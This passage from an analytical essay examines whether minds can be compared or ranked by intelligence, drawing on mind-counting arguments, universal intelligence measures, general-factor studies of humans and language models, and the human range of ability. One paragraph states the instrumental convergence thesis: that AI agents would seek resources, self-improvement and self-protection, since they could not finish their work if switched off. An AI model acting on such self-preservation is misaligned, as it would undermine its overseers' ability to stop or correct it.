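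Yampolskiy asks, but does not answer, whether two programs could combine into one mind, whether one mind could split into several, and whether one could gradually turn into another. He argues that copies of a mind would immediately begin to have different experiences and would become as different as twins. Kelly (2017), in *Why we need to create AI that thinks in ways that we can't even imagine*, says that human intelligence occupies only a small corner of what is possible, and lists minds that might be superior to it. They include a hive of very smart minds that is unaware of being a hive, a mind that helps one person and is useless to anyone else, and a mind that can change its own code.

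Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Pausing a mind or speeding it up changes only when it has its thoughts. Copying and merging together could matter much more. If a mind made a thousand copies of itself, each copy read a different book, and the copies then merged into one mind that had read them all, that mind would have learned in a way that no person can. But nobody knows how to merge minds like ours, and describing a mind does not show that anyone could build it. Kelly calls his list a fanciful exercise.

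Design freedom is still better evidence than shared human biology for the claim that minds can differ in kind, because some of these features already exist in language models, which operators can stop, copy and rewind.

### Minds as numbers

Yampolskiy tries to show how large the space of possible minds is by counting them. He treats minds as programs, and any program's string of 0s and 1s can be read as a whole number. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he starts with a mind whose favourite number is N, then copies it and changes the favourite number to N + 1. Each repetition produces a different mind. By contrast, he estimates that only about 100 billion human minds have ever existed.

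Infinitely many minds can have very little variety. The ones in this proof differ only in their favourite number. If that is enough to make minds different, the original could just as well be a human mind, and the proof would then give infinitely many minds that nobody could distinguish from a person's except by asking for that number. Real brains can't store numbers of unlimited size, but neither can any other physical system. Yampolskiy's comparison makes humans look rare because he compares humans who have actually lived with programs that could exist. The same comparison would make all the AI systems that anyone ever builds look just as rare.

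It is also hard to tell which programs are minds. Yampolskiy proposes listing every mind by going through the whole numbers in order and keeping those that encode one. But Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure that always determines whether a program behaves in a particular way. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on each check, which makes the method workable but could exclude minds that take a long time to show what they can do. He also considers counting a universal Turing machine as a mind, and one such machine needs only 22 instructions. If something that simple counts, the space includes an enormous number of uninteresting minds that most people leave out when they imagine it.

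### Why "most minds" needs a measure

*Artificial Fun*, by Yampolskiy and Soenke Ziesche, concludes that most possible minds are smarter than ours and compares this conclusion to the Copernican revolution, which removed the Earth from the centre of the universe. The word "most" is a problem for this conclusion, as is the gap between differences in kind between minds and differences in their level of intelligence.

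With Yampolskiy's method, we can make infinitely many minds less intelligent than people by copying a program about as capable as a mouse and storing a different number in each copy's memory. We can also make infinitely many minds more intelligent than people if we start with a program more capable than any human, assuming there is one.

If you list these minds alternately, one smarter than us and then one duller, forever, half the minds on the list are smarter than us. If you instead put 99 smarter minds before each duller one, 99% of the minds on the list are smarter than us. The second list also contains every mind exactly once, because neither supply ever runs out. Putting 99 duller minds before each smarter one would make the figure 1%.

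Giving every member of a finite group an equal share settles what "most" means. That doesn't work for an infinite list of minds, because equal shares add up to infinity if each is more than zero and to zero if each is zero. Some minds therefore have to count for more than others, and how much more depends on the measure.

One natural measure gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The programs must form a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on form such a code, because each one ends at its first 0.

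| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Total weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 87.5% |
| 1110 | 4 | 1/16 | 93.75% |

The ten shortest programs have 99.9% of the weight, and the infinitely many others share the remaining 0.1%. Every infinite prefix-free code is similar. A series of coin tosses can begin with at most one of the programs, so their weights can never add up to more than 1. The programs beyond some finite length must therefore have almost no weight in total. This argument sets no upper limit on that length, which could be billions of bits.

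Under this measure, a mind counts for about a million times more if its program is 20 bits shorter. If every mind smarter than a human needed a very long program, most minds would be less intelligent than us, which is the opposite of what *Artificial Fun* concludes. But a smart mind might not need a long program, because a short program for learning could become very capable after enough experience. Yampolskiy calls a mind "elegant" if a description much shorter than its full program can produce it, and notes that no general method can find the length of the shortest description. So even with this measure, nobody knows what share of minds is smarter than us.

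The answer also depends on the programming language. For example, we can modify any prefix-free language by putting a 1 in front of every program and letting the single digit 0 stand for a complete human mind. The new language is still prefix-free and can still express every mind, but that one human mind now has at least half of the total weight. This language is contrived, but the definition of the measure allows it.

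Physical limits could make the number of possible minds finite, so that each could again be given equal weight. But if minds can carry irrelevant data, as they do in Yampolskiy's proof, a typical mind would then, oddly, fill the largest possible memory, mostly with junk. This is because each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings of bits, so more than half of all strings up to any maximum length have exactly that length.

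The visible share of the light spectrum also depends on the choice of scale, but people agree more about what they are measuring there than they do for minds. Evidence that human minds are a small part of the space of possible minds has to come from actual differences in how minds work, not from counting programs.

### Octopuses, bee swarms and cells

Minds can vary at least as much as they do on Earth. People and octopuses evolved large brains separately, since their last common ancestor, which lived more than 500 million years ago, was probably a small worm-like animal. More than half of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

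Shanahan nevertheless considers octopuses only mildly exotic within the space of possible minds. A diver can follow an octopus, look it in the eye, offer it new objects and often see some purpose in what it does. Shanahan reports that a 2021 scientific review found that octopuses meet seven of eight criteria for sentience, and that UK law has recognised them as sentient since 2022. Although sentience concerns experience rather than intelligence, scientists reached their conclusion by studying behaviour and nervous systems they could make sense of. Shanahan expects extraterrestrial life to differ from us far more than octopuses do, which is plausible, but there are no known examples to check this against.

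A honeybee swarm looking for a new home can compare sites even though most of its scouts visit only one. Scouts inspect holes in trees and come back to dance. They dance longer for better sites, which sends more scouts there, and once enough bees have gathered at one site, the swarm moves in. In a human committee, by contrast, each member can usually consider all the options.

In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Levin (2024) describes humans and today's AI systems as just two data points on a spectrum of intelligent beings. In a talk, *TAME video my recording trimmed*, he treats the growth of a body as a form of collective intelligence. A possible example is a salamander that loses a leg. Whether the cut is near the foot or the shoulder, the remaining cells build what is missing and then stop. According to ACM's profile *Michael Levin*, he hopes to use the problem-solving abilities of cells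 to treat birth defects and cancer and to regenerate tissue.

Salamander cells can regrow a leg, but how much this adds to the variety of minds depends on what counts as solving a problem. If it means reaching the same result from different starting points, the cells do it, but so does a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever you put it down. If it means coping with many types of situation, including new ones, biologists would have to show how flexible each tissue is. A broad enough definition of intelligence will count cells as minds without any new discovery about them.

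Levin could accept part of this objection. He says that words such as "mind" and "machine" have never had sharp boundaries, and that people should treat them as ways for systems to relate to one another. By that standard, calling a tissue intelligent is reasonable if doing so helps biologists control it, for instance by finding a signal that makes cells rebuild a limb without instructions for each cell. Such success would be a good reason to use the word, but it would not show that cells have anything like plans or beliefs.

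Many readers objected to putting humans and AI in the same space of minds. In Noema's *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, Levin suspects that their outrage often comes from dread about the future. He may be right about some readers, but this does not answer an objection about definitions.

People can also define intelligence too narrowly. Noema's *What Counts As A Mind?* points out that human perceptions and preferences have shaped how scientists look for intelligence. It cites the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín, who criticises the assumption that a mind needs neurons or behaviour we might recognise. If researchers test only for familiar behaviour, they may underestimate how much minds vary.

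### Minds that are likely to arise

Octopuses and people separately evolved eyes of the same basic type, with a lens that focuses an image on a light-sensitive surface. Light obeys the same laws for both, and there are only so many good ways to form a sharp image. The parallel that Zaidi and colleagues found between colour processing in mantis shrimps and primates suggests that brains can also evolve similar solutions separately. Animals that chase moving prey benefit from predicting where it will go, and animals that hide food benefit from remembering where it is.

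Limits on computation could also make minds more alike. Real minds can't solve large problems by trying every possibility, so, as Yampolskiy notes, they have to use shortcuts that give good enough answers. Many minds that are possible in theory would therefore be useless in practice. The rest would all have limited time, memory and energy, so they might discover some of the same shortcuts.

Minds with different goals might behave alike too. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents would share a fairly small number of intermediate aims, whatever their final goals. Yampolskiy describes a similar list by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which includes acquiring resources, improving oneself and protecting oneself. A mind that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to make paperclips could both use more computers, and neither could finish its work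 if somebody switched it off.

Training on human work also shapes large language models, which is why Levin calls them chimeras. Researchers have started to measure whether different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways.

The minds we should expect to meet could therefore vary much less than the minds that could exist. Suppose there were 1,000 possible designs, but 95% of the minds that evolution and engineers produced had one of the same ten. Another way to measure variety is to weight each design by its chance of arising, which would be more useful than program length for predicting what aliens or future AI systems will be like. But nobody can calculate this measure, because the chances depend on where life begins and what engineers decide to build.

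Different solutions can also work for the same problem. A dragonfly catches prey using compound eyes, which form images differently from ours, and aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Sloman later stressed that different architectures can succeed in different ways, each with its own trade-offs. Kelly expects engineers to look for unfamiliar designs on purpose, because he thinks the most important machines are those that do things people can't do at all.

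Strong convergence would weaken the claim about kind, at least for minds that are likely to arise, but not the claim about level.

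## Whether intelligence can be ordered on one scale

Octopuses, bee swarms and language models may each be intelligent in their own way. Calling human intelligence a narrow band also assumes that such minds can be ordered on one scale, with some below or above humans.

Calling human intelligence a narrow band also requires a measure of width, which an order doesn't supply. Suppose three systems answer 50%, 90% and 99% of a set of questions correctly. If we subtract their scores, the gap between the lower two is 40 points and the gap between the upper two is only 9. If we instead compare their mistakes by ratio, the upper gap is larger, because the middle system makes a fifth as many mistakes as the worst, while the best makes a tenth as many as the middle one. The order is the same either way, but whether the upper two are close together depends on the measure, just as the visible share of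 the spectrum depends on the choice of scale.

When systems are scored on more than one task, even their order is open to dispute. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.2 on another, while system B scores 0.4 and 0.6. To get one number for each system, we have to decide how much each task counts, and that decision determines which system ranks higher.

| Weights on the two tasks | A's total | B's total |
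|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 | 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34 | 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56 |

A scores higher whenever the first task has more than four-ninths of the weight. The systems are the same in both rows, so anyone who wants to rank minds on one scale must either justify a particular weighting or show that the choice makes little difference.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

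In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) make the most ambitious attempt to justify a weighting. They wanted a measure of intelligence that did not depend on what humans are good at. They imagine an agent that chooses actions and an environment that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should notice and change its guess.

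Their measure adds up an agent's success in every such environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent |
| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence |
| μ | an environment; the sum covers every computable one whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
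| K(μ) | the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should expect simple patterns. An IQ test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The answer 10 fits the rule "add two", but 58 fits the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 58 as k goes from 1 to 5. People regard 10 as the intelligent answer because its rule is simpler.

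The weights are very unequal. An agent that earns half the possible reward in an environment with a 10-bit description adds 512 times as much to its score as one that earns all the reward in an environment with a 20-bit description. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, gets a very low score because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude learner that only records which actions have earned reward would score higher. One that also remembered the previous step would score higher still, because it could learn to alternate between two actions where that earns more reward.

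AIXI gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's scale. It is a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward, given everything it has observed. No computer could run AIXI, and no program can work out K for every environment, so people can only estimate scores by testing agents on samples of environments. Humans have a place on the scale too, but nobody knows where it is. Much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether some machine learning programs might compare well with humans.

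### How the reference machine can reverse the ranking

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the measure requires choosing a computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They admitted that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. In one of its examples, only the agent's first action matters. An agent that goes left receives the maximum reward whatever it does later, and an agent that goes right receives nothing. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. With such a machine, every agent that starts by going left scores more than 0.999, and every agent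 that starts by going right scores less than 0.001. If AIXI goes right, it ranks among the least intelligent agents, while a program that goes left and then does nothing ranks among the most intelligent.

One such machine checks whether a program starts with ten 1s. If it does, the machine ignores them and runs the rest as an ordinary computer would. If it doesn't, the machine runs the left-or-right environment. Each 1 halves the weight of whatever follows, so the ordinary environments together have less than a thousandth of the total weight.

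Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of any program, which Legg and Hutter found somewhat reassuring. In the example, that number is ten. Ten extra bits barely change the length of a long program, but they divide its weight by 1,024.

Leike and Hutter prove that any agent a computer can run scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine, and that AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum under another. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

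These machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to find a principle that rules them out. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines can imitate one another, but the calculation had no stable answer. We could require the machine to be simple, but we would then have to choose a machine for judging simplicity. Leike and Hutter have shown that changing the machine can reverse rankings, but not that rankings differ between machines a sensible person might pick. Legg and Hutter found that, for the simple agents they considered, natural choices of machine made little difference to the order. Nobody has shown whether that also holds for humans and very unfamiliar minds.

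The left-or-right environment also illustrates the problem of width. Every agent falls into one of two separate bands, each a thousandth of the scale wide. Humans would share a band with every other agent that made the same first move.

### The case against a single scale

A more basic objection is that intelligence can't be ordered on one scale. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, says that people imagine intelligence as if it were loudness, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses at the loud end and future machines louder still. He compares this to the old idea of an evolutionary ladder, with fish, reptiles and mammals on successive rungs below us. Biologists have abandoned the ladder because bacteria and cockroaches have been reproducing successfully for as long as our ancestors have.

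Kelly challenges his readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, a gorilla and an octopus. He says that no scientific evidence supports any particular order, though the animals clearly differ in how they think. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other things. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that machines will be different from us rather than above us.

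That conclusion is too strong, because if one mind did better than another at everything, most people would call it smarter without first agreeing on weights. Kelly replies that this won't happen, because engineers always face trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. But a machine can surpass people without matching specialist programs. It can play chess worse than the best chess program and translate worse than the best translation program, and still do both better than any person.

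Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the argument more carefully. They point out that a forecast of exponential growth in intelligence assumes a scale, since a graph of that growth needs a quantity on the vertical axis. Someone constructing the scale would have to list the types of task, weight each one, measure a system's performance on all of them and combine the results, and might want a formula that keeps the total low for a system that is very bad at something important. Whatever score one such model gives a system, say 3.56, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

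Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using humans as the standard doesn't solve this problem. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so they could serve as the standard instead. People do well in the environments they are used to, but most of their plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it anthropocentric to give extra weight to the tasks and places that suit us. They think the search for an unbiased list of tasks is either hopeless or bound to produce several equally reasonable lists that give different results.

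Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the linear view to climbing a mountain. Hikers may take different paths to the summit, but all of them must pass the three-quarter mark. On the linear view, a machine on its way to superhuman intelligence must pass the human level, even if its mix of abilities is never like ours. They deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

They also say that, to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated, a single number discards a huge amount of information. This part of the argument can be tested.

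### Abilities that rise and fall together

The choice of weights matters less if people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. For example, if three students score 20, 50 and 80 in one subject and 30, 55 and 85 respectively in another, every weighting of the two subjects ranks them the same way.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others, even very different ones, and proposed that a single factor, *g* or general intelligence, explained this. Researchers study such patterns with factor analysis and related methods. They make a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, then rescale the columns so that scores on every test are equally spread out. They then look for the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much of the variation in the table as possible.

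The best total of scores from five unrelated tests captures only a fifth of their variation. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the total captures (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation, which is 60% when r is 0.5 and 100% when r is 1. Factor analysis in the strict sense also separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to AI by treating tasks as test questions and language models as the people answering them, but describes this analogy as mathematical, not cognitive.

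In people, the first factor typically captures 40–60% of the variation, according to evidence reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Krakauer adds that general factors from independently assembled sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. This is a good answer to the worry about Model X and Model Y, at least for humans, because two reasonable sets of mental tests put people in almost the same order. Critics such as the psychologist Robert Sternberg reply that the tests favour analytical reasoning over creative and practical reasoning, and that a different sort of test might give a different order.

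The pattern is even stronger in language models. Krakauer analysed 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. In an earlier and larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac (2024), a general factor captured 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

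| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation captured by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, allowing for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

Newer models are better at nearly everything, which could by itself make their benchmark scores correlate. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate among children aged 4 to 14, since both increase with age. Krakauer therefore adjusted for release date by calculating how far each model scored above or below what its date would predict. The average correlation between benchmarks was then 0.71, and (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5 gives the 77% in the table. So most of the pattern remains after the adjustment, although Krakauer calls his findings provisional because the sample is small.

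He also thinks that the general factor is weakening as models become more specialised. On four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend.

His other evidence for specialisation is that the benchmarks tended to correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average, once he had removed the general factor. But removing the factor would produce this result by itself. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting a model's average score from each of its scores. The five differences must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. If the differences all vary by the same amount across models, their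 average correlation is exactly −0.25. The pairs of benchmarks that still correlated positively are more informative. Models that were unusually good at school mathematics for their overall level also tended to be unusually good at programming, and the same was true of competition mathematics and advanced science.

Other analyses have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an analysis of 29 models in which the largest factor, comprehension, accounted for only 33% of the shared variation. But the abilities were not independent, since comprehension correlated with reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43).

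A general factor can also miss an ability that the benchmarks leave out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave language models picture puzzles in which the model must work out what belongs in the empty ninth square of a grid. Scores on these puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on general benchmarks. The study tested ten models at most, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that including more puzzles like these among the benchmarks would weaken the general factor and perhaps change the models' ranking.

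### Whether all minds share the factor

A general factor is a pattern in scores, and many causes could produce it. Suppose two tests each draw on six unrelated skills, three of which they share. If all the skills vary equally and count equally, scores on the two tests will have a correlation of 0.5, even though no general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this kind for human scores in 1916. Others suggest that skills help one another develop, as when better reading leads to better knowledge of history.

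The way language models are developed gives further reasons to expect a common factor in their scores. Krakauer notes that developers train them on overlapping text from the internet, build them on the same basic design, and try to improve their scores on the same benchmarks. A company that spends more on a new model usually improves all of its scores at once. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Krakauer cites, argues that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can increase skill without making a system better at reasoning in general. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac thought that acquired knowledge explained their results better than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems did.

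The factor also depends on which systems you test. Suppose three language models score 20, 50 and 80 on one task and the same on another, so the correlation between the tasks is 1. Now add two specialised programs, one that scores 100 and 0 and one that scores 0 and 100. The correlation across all five systems falls to −0.47. Real specialists of this kind include chess programs and programs that predict protein structures, which researchers exclude from these analyses because they can't take the tests.

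Finding out whether all possible minds share a general factor would require a fair sample of them, and drawing that sample would require the same arbitrary choice of measure as saying what "most" minds are like. The existing samples contain humans, some animals and language models that learned from human writing. Krakauer mentions evidence of a general factor in mice, but a general factor within each species wouldn't put people and mice on the same scale.

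If two kinds of mind find the same tasks harder, that is some evidence that they belong on the same scale. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which parts of their tests were difficult for 11 people and for ten models from 2025. For two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the pattern of difficulty matched people's about as well as people's patterns matched one another. For the other eight, the correlation with people was close to zero or negative. This was a small study of a few tests, but if it is typical, a single ranking of difficulty fits some language models much better than others.

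### Scales with and without a human standard

One response to the problem of weights is to openly accept a human standard. Krakauer reports that Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their list of abilities on a theory of human intelligence with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrower skills at the bottom. Such a scale can show how closely a machine resembles a capable person, but it is less suited to exploring other possible kinds of intelligence, because the list would omit any ability that no human has.

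Other scales use units that don't depend on people. Legg and Hutter discuss a test that measures how few bits a system needs to store a text. A system that predicts the next letter well needs fewer, since it only has to record where its predictions went wrong. In 2007, they gave figures of about 1.5 bits per character of English for the best programs and about 1 bit for people. A bit means the same for any system, though people still wrote the text. They also mention the criticism that a young child knows a great deal about getting around in the world but would do badly at compressing an encyclopedia.

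Researchers can also describe a task by what it demands. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, a person or model searches boxes for tokens and has to avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. The easy version has eight boxes and one token at a time, and the hard version has twelve boxes and two tokens. Researchers could extend the test to 20 or 100 boxes and rate each system by the largest number it could search without a mistake. This would give one ability a proper scale that extends above the best human. A set of such scales would give each mind a profile, but reducing the profile to one number would again raise the problem of how to weight the abilities.

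### Comparisons that need no single scale

Some minds rank above others however the tasks are weighted. If a system C scored 0.95 and 0.65 on the two tasks introduced at the beginning, it would beat both A and B on each task and therefore under every weighting. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

Agents can be ordered on one scale of intelligence only for a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that when the list includes every computable environment, no agent dominates another. If two agents act differently in the same situation, one environment leads both to that situation, then rewards the first agent's action and punishes the second's, and another environment does the reverse. Most such environments are as artificial as the one that rewards going left, so leaving them out is reasonable, but someone has to decide which environments to keep.

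Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If two systems are equally likely to win each of ten unrelated tasks, the chance that one of them wins all ten is 1 in 512. A general factor makes dominance much more common because abilities then rise and fall together, and this holds even if nobody knows what causes the factor.

People don't have to agree on exact weights to rank A above B. A beats B whenever the first task has more than four-ninths of the weight, so people who give it half and people who give it nine-tenths will both put A first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a comparison like this when they say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

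In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, the computer scientist Rosenbloom (2023) orders types of intelligence by what they include. Immediate intelligence means choosing good actions now. Cumulative intelligence adds learning throughout a lifetime, and full-spectrum intelligence adds language, cooperation, awareness and other human traits. Each level contains the one before, so they can be ranked without deciding how much each ability counts. But a system can achieve any level well or badly, so an excellent system at a low level might outperform a poor one at a high level on most tasks. Rosenbloom also admits that his list for the highest level is partly ad hoc.

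The claim about level also doesn't need a single scale. On any sensible weighting of ordinary intellectual tasks, a sped-up copy of a human brain would rank above the original, and a mind that equalled the best people in every field and surpassed them in many would rank above those people. But a machine that proved theorems better than any mathematician and couldn't follow a simple conversation would rank above us on some weightings and below us on others, and we couldn't determine which weighting to use by testing it further.

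## How far apart human abilities are

Researchers can test the claim about how far apart human abilities are without one scale for all minds. They can measure how much people differ at a given task, or how long AI took to get from the level of the worst people to the level of the best. People who disagree about whether the human range is narrow often have different measurements in mind.

### Yudkowsky's diagram

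The best-known picture of a narrow human range comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He says that in everyday life people imagine intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own line begins with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein close together, and continues far past Einstein to imagined planet-sized computers. Bostrom used the same comparison in his 2014 book to illustrate how large an advantage he expected machines to have over brains.

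The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to his own childhood reading of science fiction, but admitted that fiction is not evidence.

The line has no units, so the gap between the village idiot and Einstein could mean at least three things: how much the structure of their brains differs, how much better Einstein does at various tasks, or how much effort engineers would need to turn an AI as capable as the village idiot into one as capable as Einstein.

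These distances can be very different. Deleting one character from a chess program can make it crash whenever it starts. The broken program has almost the same design as the working one, but it can't play at all. A programmer who knows where the character was could fix it in seconds, while one who had never seen a working chess program might need years to write one. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research project AI Impacts, gives the example of brain-dead people, who often have nearly the same cognitive architecture as healthy people. This does not mean that engineers could easily get from an AI at the level of a dead human to one at the level of a living human.

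Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about design, and he calls the distance from the village idiot to Einstein tiny "in the space of brain designs". When a reader asked whether the picture would look the same if it showed accomplishments instead, he replied that this was less obvious, but that he didn't expect the two pictures to differ much. He wanted to measure whatever produces accomplishments. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum, he would achieve less than the other but be just as intelligent.

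Many readers cared more about effort, because it affects how much warning people would get before AI surpassed them. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) imagines an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. If the human range is tiny, the AI might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. His earlier *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) calls a gradual rise past the human level a slow takeoff and a sudden acceleration around that level a fast takeoff.

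### Similar brains with different abilities

Yudkowsky argues that any two people are closer in design to each other than to a chimpanzee. The better evidence for this is his argument about sexual reproduction, which implies that nearly everyone must share the same complicated brain parts. He also points out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, but chimpanzees have these too, so this doesn't support his claim.

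Brain size gives a less clear result. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains was 450 cubic centimetres, and the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's was 550 to 775. Alexander treats the two gaps as about equal, but the first is 58% to 82% of the second. Brain size is also a weak guide to ability. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, puts its correlation with intelligence in humans at about a third.

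AI Impacts explains how people with nearly identical brain designs could differ greatly in performance. Every generation adds new harmful mutations, and natural selection slowly removes them. Suppose each child has on average one new mutation that slightly impairs the brain, and selection removes 1% of these mutations per generation. The number then settles at about 100 per person, because at that level selection removes mutations as fast as they arise. If chance alone determines how many each person inherits, about 95% of people have between 80 and 120. Some people would therefore have noticeably better brains than others, whether a better brain design was easy or almost impossible to find.

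AI Impacts says that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that this does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. So differences among people are very weak evidence of how much effort it would take to make an AI smarter. The argument also counts against Yudkowsky, because if small faults can cause large differences in performance, similar brains are weak evidence that people perform at similar levels.

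Alexander generally likes explanations based on mutations, but he thinks this one leaves out the main puzzle. It explains why people differ, but the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein.

The same kind of reasoning can make the human range look small compared with what lies above it. Alexander mentions a calculation by Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken to its logical conclusion, could produce people 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and only about one person in 700 is more than three above average. A simple model shows how this is possible. Suppose intelligence depends on 10,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version, and everyone has an even chance of getting either one. The average person has 5,000 good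 versions. The standard deviation is half the square root of 10,000, which is 50, so nearly everyone has between 4,850 and 5,150. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations.

In this model, all of humanity occupies about 3% of the range that human genes allow. But the model assumes that each good version adds the same amount no matter how many others a person has. Nobody has ever had 6,000 good versions in this model, let alone 10,000, so we can't tell from the differences among living people whether the benefits would keep adding up.

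### Wechsler's ratios

The psychologist David Wechsler tried to measure the human range directly in *The Range of Human Capacities* (Wechsler, 1935), which collected measurements of bodies and abilities from about 90 studies. According to Stephenson's (1936) review, Wechsler took the second-lowest and second-highest person in each thousand and divided the higher figure by the lower. Leaving out the lowest and highest people reduced the effect of errors.

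| Measurement | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning | 3.81 |

Stephenson found these ratios strikingly small, and people who think the human range is narrow still cite them. The ratio for hard learning is above the limit Wechsler had once suggested for all such ratios, about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

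A ratio is meaningful only if zero on the scale means none of the thing being measured. Zero kilograms is no weight at all, so a person who weighs 100 kilograms weighs twice as much as one who weighs 50, and the ratio is the same in pounds. Zero degrees Celsius is just the freezing point of water, so the ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. Temperatures of 36 and 37.5°C have a ratio of 1.04, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 96.8 and 99.5, have a ratio of 1.03.

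IQ has no true zero either. Modern tests set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so Wechsler's two people would score about 55 and 145, a ratio of 2.6. If psychologists had set the average at 1,000 instead, the same people would score 955 and 1,045, a ratio of 1.09. In 1935, testers often calculated a child's IQ by dividing mental age by actual age, but this method has the same problem, because a child with a mental age of twelve is not twice as intelligent as one with a mental age of six. Wechsler's figure for IQ therefore doesn't measure how far apart people are in intelligence.

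Stephenson had a similar objection. On an intelligence test for applicants to University College London, people in the two positions that Wechsler used scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. Stephenson said that a longer test would increase the ratio further, and that testing a wider range of people could raise it into the hundreds. The ratio also depends on which questions are included. If the examiners added 100 questions that everyone could answer, the scores would be 150 and 500, and the ratio would fall to 3.3. If they removed 45 questions that both people had answered correctly, the ratio would rise to 71.

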